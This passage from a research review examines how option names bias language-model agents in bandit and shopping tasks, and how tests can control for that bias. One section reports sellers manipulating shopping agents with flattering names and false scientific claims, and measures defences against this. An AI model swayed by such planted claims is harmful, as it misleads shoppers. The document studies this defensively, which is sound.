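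### How far do the bandit results carry over?

The bandit result that best applies to tool and product choice is that models use names to make a first guess. Shop and brand names clearly influence choices when the options are otherwise equal. This influence probably comes from what the model has learned about the shop or brand, as with "Arid Desert", rather than from the tone of the word, as with "Phenomenal".

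Agents that choose tools and products may also fail to correct for a misleading name, but these experiments didn't test this, because no agent bought a product, learned that it was bad and then chose again. The sizes of the bandit effects can't be assumed to apply here either. Most of these tests used equally good options, so choosing by name caused no regret.

Unlike a bandit agent, a shopping agent can see the price and rating of every product before choosing, so an unpromising name doesn't keep it from seeing the evidence in a product's favour. When an invented skincare brand had clearly better specifications, the models in Chu and Hou's study chose the famous brand only 3% of the time.

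Shopping becomes more like a bandit problem when information is missing. Song and colleagues noticed that when a listing gave no price, agents sometimes chose a preferred shop on the grounds that it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings lowered the preferred shop's share by 3 to 28 points in all five models they tested.

### The motive to choose a flattering name

In the semantic bandit, an agent could in principle learn how often names are accurate. In a market, that accuracy can change in response to agents' choices. If agents favour tools with impressive names, every developer has a reason to pick one, including the developers of poor tools, and names become less informative. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) makes this point about descriptions, by analogy with economic work on markets where buyers can't check quality. If nobody can verify the descriptions, a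 catalogue of tools can become uninformative.

Chu and Hou's experiment on competing brands shows how this could happen, although it used invented scientific claims in the brands' descriptions, not their names. When one of the nine unknown brands made such a claim, the famous brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. It recovered to 55% when three brands made the claim, 75% with six and 94% with all nine. By then the claim no longer distinguished the unknown brands from each other, so the models mostly went back to recommending the famous one. But no unknown brand could safely drop the claim while others kept it, because across 1,414 trials the models never recommended an unknown brand without a claim when a rival made one.

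Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best individually and all end up worse off. The comparison is inexact because the unknown brands ended up slightly better off, going from no recommendations to sharing about 6% of them when all nine made the claim. Shoppers lose more clearly, since they receive advice based on false evidence.

A well-known brand name is harder to exploit in this way, because a rival can call its cream "Phenomenal" but can't call it CeraVe. The brand's reputation may still be out of date, or give a large company an advantage that its current product doesn't deserve.

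### Which defences have researchers measured?

Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the suitable tools and a program pick one of them at random. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias towards particular tools and list positions from 0.38 to 0.09. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of suitable ones. Random choice is fair between equally good tools, but it cannot favour a better one.

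Sneh and colleagues tested two defences that act on the listing's text. One paraphrases it, and the other filters out text to which a language model assigns low probability. Both made the agents spread their choices more evenly. Neither checks whether a claim is true, so a plausible false claim could pass through both.

Instructions to the agent had mixed results, as warnings did in the semantic bandit. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, telling shopping agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Song and colleagues found that telling models a shop's web address had no relation to the product's price changed the preferred shop's share by at most about one point. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered that share by 7 to 23 points, but this instruction replaces one assumption with another that may be false.

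The more promising remedy was to change the training data. Three small models initially chose Amazon's product over an equally good one from a rival shop 54% to 63% of the time. That fell to 50% to 52% after they were trained on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time. A developer would have to know which names to balance, and the experiment covered only four shops.

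## How can names distort a test of an agent, and how can a test control for them?

Suppose a company wants to find out which of three models explores best. It tests them on the clothing scenario from the semantic bandit, with the items labelled by rank. These are the normalised regrets that Austin and colleagues measured in that scenario, where lower is better:

| Names | OLMo | Qwen3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
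| Correct rank words | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Swapped rank words | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

With correct labels, OLMo comes first and Gemini last. With random strings or swapped labels, the order is exactly reversed. UCB1, at 0.15, would tie for last place in the first row. A company that tested only with correct labels would therefore choose the model that explores worst.

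Austin and colleagues warn that a test with natural names measures "a mixture of reward-driven reasoning and semantic prior exploitation" in unknown proportions. Adding tests with neutral and misleading names makes it possible to estimate how much each contributes.

### Splitting a score

With rank words in the plain bandit, Qwen3 scored 0.00 when the names were helpful and 0.79 when they were misleading, against 0.16 with random strings. By subtraction, it gained 0.16 from right names and lost 0.63 from wrong ones. (Austin and colleagues report the scores but not this split.)

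The score of 0.16 is the best estimate of how well Qwen3 learns from rewards alone. Regret can't fall below zero, so the gain can't be larger than 0.16. A model that relies on names slightly and one that relies on them completely could therefore show the same gain. The loss can be as large as 0.84, so it is a better measure of how strongly the model relies on names.

Using right and wrong names equally often doesn't remove their effect. Qwen3's average score over the two conditions is about 0.40, more than twice its score with random strings, because the wrong names hurt it more than the right names helped. A test also needs a neutral condition, such as random strings.

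There are reasons besides names to look beyond an agent's score. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave language models seven experiments from psychology and measured both how well the models performed and how they behaved. On a bandit called the horizon task, almost all the models they highlight outscored people, but most explored less than people did. The models earned their scores mainly by exploiting what they already knew.

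### What existing tests call their arms

Most bandit tests for language models use names that look neutral. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used coloured buttons in one scenario and lettered adverts in the other. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) used videos with arbitrary codes, such as "Video AA", and clothes with names such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". It also included a film-recommendation task with real titles and rewards based on real users' ratings.

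Other researchers number the arms. *TextBandit* has numbered slot machines, as do the two tasks in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. Each choice removes some cues and leaves others:

| Arms | Cues removed | Cues left |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured buttons | Praise, rank and facts about the options | Associations with colours, such as green for "go" |
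| Adverts A to E | Praise and facts about the options | Alphabetical order and school grades |
| Videos with two-letter codes | Most word meaning | Alphabetical order and accidental abbreviations, such as "TV" |
| Clothes with ornate names | Any planned link between name and reward | Praise and knowledge about garments |
| Real film titles | None | Fame, genre and likely appeal to each user |
| Numbered machines with fixed payoffs | Word meaning | A number that may predict the reward |
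| Numbered machines with payoffs redrawn for each game | Word meaning and any lasting link between number and reward | A preference for a number, which no longer helps on average |

*TextBandit* describes machine 1 as paying out 30% of the time and machine 2 as paying out 65%. If this was the same in all 500 runs, a model that simply preferred the number 2 would look like an excellent learner. Qwen3-4B's 89.2% result could reflect learning, a preference for "2", or both. Swapping the payoffs in half the runs would separate the effect of learning from that of the preference.

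Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their two-machine task by drawing new average payoffs for every game. It is less clear whether their four-machine task avoids it. The payoffs in that task start at averages of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and drift over 300 rounds, and the prompt numbers the machines from 0 to 3. If the machines are numbered in that order, a preference for high numbers helps at first, but the expected gap between the first and last machines halves about every 42 rounds.

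The same study compares models with people who saw coloured buttons or squares instead of numbers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the different interface and argue that models process text more accurately than other formats. But some of the difference between people and models could still come from the labels.

### Abstract and realistic versions of the same test

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested models from 2023 on the same bandit problems with the options presented as buttons and as adverts. They measured failure mainly by the share of runs in which the model never chose the best arm in the second half.

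With the basic prompt on the harder of two problems, GPT-4 failed in five of ten runs with buttons and all three runs with adverts. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a model that fails half the time would fail three runs out of three about one time in eight. GPT-3.5 had 20 runs in each scenario. With the same prompt and more randomness in its replies, it failed in none of the runs with buttons and half of those with adverts. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but GPT-3.5 avoided failure with the buttons largely by pressing them haphazardly. The difference reversed with another prompt, which included a hint, a summarised history and written reasoning. GPT-3.5 then failed in 55% of runs with buttons and 15% with adverts.

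One difference between the button and advert results probably has nothing to do with what the names mean. Eight of the prompts asked GPT-3.5 for a set of probabilities instead of a single choice. With buttons, its failure rate on the harder problem ranged from 15% to 55% across these prompts. With adverts, all eight produced identical summary statistics, including a failure rate of 70%. Most likely, GPT-3.5 assigned all the probability to the same letter every time, or the program defaulted to one letter when it couldn't read the answer.

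This comparison can't isolate the effect of the names because the scenario changes with them. Naming the adverts after colours would isolate it.

The main results of *EVOLvE* combine videos and clothes in a single win rate, the share of comparisons with other agents in which an agent earned significantly more. They therefore don't show whether the ornate names made a difference. The closest comparison concerns training examples. Nie and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Flash examples of UCB at work, either in the prompt or through further training:

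| Source of examples | Examples in the prompt | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem with videos | 50.2% | 54.5% |
| Hard problem with clothes | 43.0% | 65.6% |

The clothes examples worked less well in the prompt but better in training. However, the two problems also differed in the number of arms, the gap between payoffs and the format of the history, so the names may have had no effect.

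In the film task, all the language models read the same titles, so comparing them with each other can't reveal an advantage they share. LinUCB, which doesn't read titles, had a win rate of 96.4%, against 7.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with a plain history. The titles may still have helped Gemini, because the rewards were constructed as a linear function of numbers describing each user, which is the kind of problem LinUCB is built for. Testing the same models again with codes in place of the titles would measure how much the titles helped.

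### Start with the first choice

A better test starts by recording the model's first choice, which only the prompt can influence. The horizon task in *CogBench* doesn't allow this, because the agent sees four rewards from randomly determined options before it chooses for itself.

Testing first choices also takes fewer queries, since each first choice takes one query and a run of ten turns takes ten. To rule out position effects with three arms, a researcher could show 40 sets of names in all six possible orders. This would take 240 queries, as many as 24 full runs.

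The same check shows whether supposedly neutral names are neutral. If a model starts with the blue button in half of all runs instead of a fifth, and the order of the buttons doesn't explain it, colours aren't a neutral naming scheme for that model. Drawing new random strings for every run is safer, because a preference for one string then can't affect the whole test.

### Cross the names with the rewards and positions

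The next step is to pair every name with every payoff equally often. Three names and three payoffs allow six arrangements. Austin and colleagues used only two of them, and the middle name matched its payoff in both. Across all six, the names give no information about the rewards. Five arms allow 120 arrangements, but five rotations are enough to pair each name with each payoff once.

A test also needs to control for the order in which it lists the options. Austin and colleagues shuffle the list for every run, which balances the positions only on average. In ten shuffled runs with three arms, the best arm has an 18% chance of coming first at most once or at least six times. A model that tends to pick the first option would then get an unusually bad or good score by luck. Researchers can prevent this by counterbalancing, which means rotating the names, positions and rewards on a fixed schedule.

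Crossing also makes it possible to express a name's influence in units of reward. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent's choices with a formula in which the probability of choosing arm k in round t is proportional to

$$\exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_k(t) + \varphi\,S_k(t) + \rho\,I_k(t)\,]\}$$

Q is the reward the agent expects from the arm, and S is its uncertainty about that reward. I is 1 if the agent chose the arm in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so ρ measures a tendency to repeat choices. The formula gives every arm the same starting estimate and has no term for a preference for particular names. If a model prefers the number 2, that preference may therefore appear as something else, such as a tendency to repeat choices.

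A researcher could add a term ωm_k inside the square brackets, with m_k equal to 1 for a promising name, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an unpromising one. If the estimate of ω were 20, a promising name would influence the choice as much as 20 extra points of expected reward. The estimate would be unreliable if the best arm always had the best name, because after a few rounds the name and the expected reward would favour the same choice.

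### How many runs, and how many names?

Qwen3's loss of 0.63 from misleading rank words is very uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. Nearly all the uncertainty is in its score of 0.79 with the misleading words. Its score with random strings barely varied, since every run tried all three arms and the average was just above the lowest score possible when doing so.

The study reports averages and not individual runs, but the spread has a limit. Qwen3's first three choices cost it at least 0.25 in every misleading run, and no run can score above 1. For n scores between a and b with an average of m, the standard error is at most

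$$\sqrt{\frac{(b-m)(m-a)}{n-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-0.79)(0.79-0.25)}{9}} \approx 0.11$$

With ten runs, a 95% range extends about 2.26 standard errors, or 0.25, in each direction, so the loss could be anywhere from about 0.38 to its maximum of 0.84. Wrong names clearly did harm, but how much is uncertain by a factor of about two. Narrowing the range to 0.1 in each direction could take nearly 50 runs.

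With 10 or 20 runs of 100 turns, Krishnamurthy and colleagues couldn't distinguish successful methods from unsuccessful ones by reward alone. Many of their models either found the best arm early or hardly ever chose it, so the averages were noisy. They counted failed runs instead, which gave a clearer signal without requiring more runs. A test of names could likewise count the runs in which the model never tries the arm with the worst name.

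More runs with the same names don't show whether a result holds for other names. If a test uses M sets of names and repeats each one R times, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{names}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{M R}}$$

Here σ_names is how much the true result varies from one set of names to another, and σ_runs is how much the result varies between repeats with the same set. Extra repeats shrink only the second term.

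Suppose a model has strong but arbitrary tastes. In half of all name pairs it picks the more promising name 90% of the time, and in the other half 10% of the time. Its average is 50%, so it has no general ability to read names. For this model σ_names is 0.4 and σ_runs is 0.3, and a researcher with 256 queries could spend them in several ways:

| Name pairs | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
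| 1 | 256 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.03 |

RAGEN's transfer test, which has 256 prompts about Librarian and Trader, corresponds to the first row. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 for any 256 answers, but that figure is valid for name-reading in general only in the last row.

The rank words in the semantic bandit have the same limitation, because all ten runs used one set of words. The range from 0.38 to 0.84 therefore applies only to those three words. A broader test would include sets such as "Top, Middle, Bottom" and "Gold, Silver, Bronze". The sentiment condition makes better use of ten runs because it draws new adjectives for each one. If a test repeats a set, the researcher should first average that set's results, then calculate the uncertainty from the differences between sets.

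### Include an agent that can't read names

Austin and colleagues ran UCB1 10,000 times per condition as a baseline. An algorithm like this can also check the test itself, because it doesn't interpret the names and so should score the same under every naming scheme, apart from chance. If it doesn't, something other than the model's reading of the names must differ between the conditions, such as the payoffs or a rule for breaking ties.

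The baseline can also show that names aren't needed to explain a result. In Zhang and colleagues' four-machine task, the models were most likely to choose the best-looking machine around round 50 and then became less consistent. UCB had a similar early peak. UCB doesn't use the machines' numbers to choose, so the peak can occur without a preference for particular numbers.

Random choice is a useful control. It should pick the better of two machines half the time, but *TextBandit* reports 31.8%. That is close to the 32.1% expected from averaging over the study's tasks with two, three, four and five machines. Chance for the models is also about 32% if their scores are averaged in the same way, or 50% if the scores come from the two-machine task. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 25.4%, which is below both. Failing to learn wouldn't by itself produce such a low score. Phi-2 may have preferred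 the wrong number, or the program may have counted unreadable answers as wrong.

### Vary the arms and turns

A short, easy test can make poor exploration look good. On the easier problem in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study, with four arms and a large gap between the best and the rest, Greedy earned slightly more than UCB in a typical run. Yet in 19% of its runs, it never chose the best arm in the second half. On the harder problem, with five arms and a smaller gap, Greedy failed this way in 48% of runs and earned clearly less than UCB. The bandit in SmartPlay, a set of games for language-model agents, was easier still, with two arms whose average payoffs differed by 0.6. GPT-4 quickly found the better one.

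The number of turns matters for the same reason. In Zhang and colleagues' two-machine task, the total regrets of people, models and algorithms after ten rounds differed by about the regret from one wrong choice. They later extended the task to 300 rounds for the models. A name that makes an agent waste one turn and a name that keeps it on the wrong arm permanently can look similar after ten turns, but not after 300. A test should therefore include at least one short and one long version, with few and many arms, and report the effect of names separately for each.

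### Are neutral names unrealistic?

In real tasks, agents can usually see the names of the options. These names are often informative, and a model that ignored them would be less useful. A test that replaces the names with random strings could therefore underrate a model that does well in practice.

This is a good reason to test with natural names too, but the two tests answer different questions. A test with neutral names measures how well an agent learns from rewards when it has nothing else to go on. A test with natural names measures how well it does when names are as reliable as they are in that test. If the names are right with probability q and otherwise swapped, the expected regret is

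$$q \times \text{helpful score} + (1-q) \times \text{misleading score}$$

In the plain bandit, Qwen3's average score with rank words is lower than its random-string score of 0.16 when q, the share of name sets that are right, is above about 80%. In the clothing scenario, names help OLMo on average when q is above 53%, because it explores badly without them. If nine sets of names in ten are right, both models do better than UCB1. Testing only with correct names is equivalent to setting q to 100%. Reporting the helpful, neutral and misleading scores separately lets readers use their own estimate of q.

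Natural names can also make a test unrealistic. The film task in *EVOLvE* uses the 10 or 30 most-watched films in its data, such as *Jurassic Park* and *The Matrix*, which appear often in a language model's training text. A service that recommends new releases must handle titles that came out after the model was trained, so a test with meaningless codes may be more realistic for that service.
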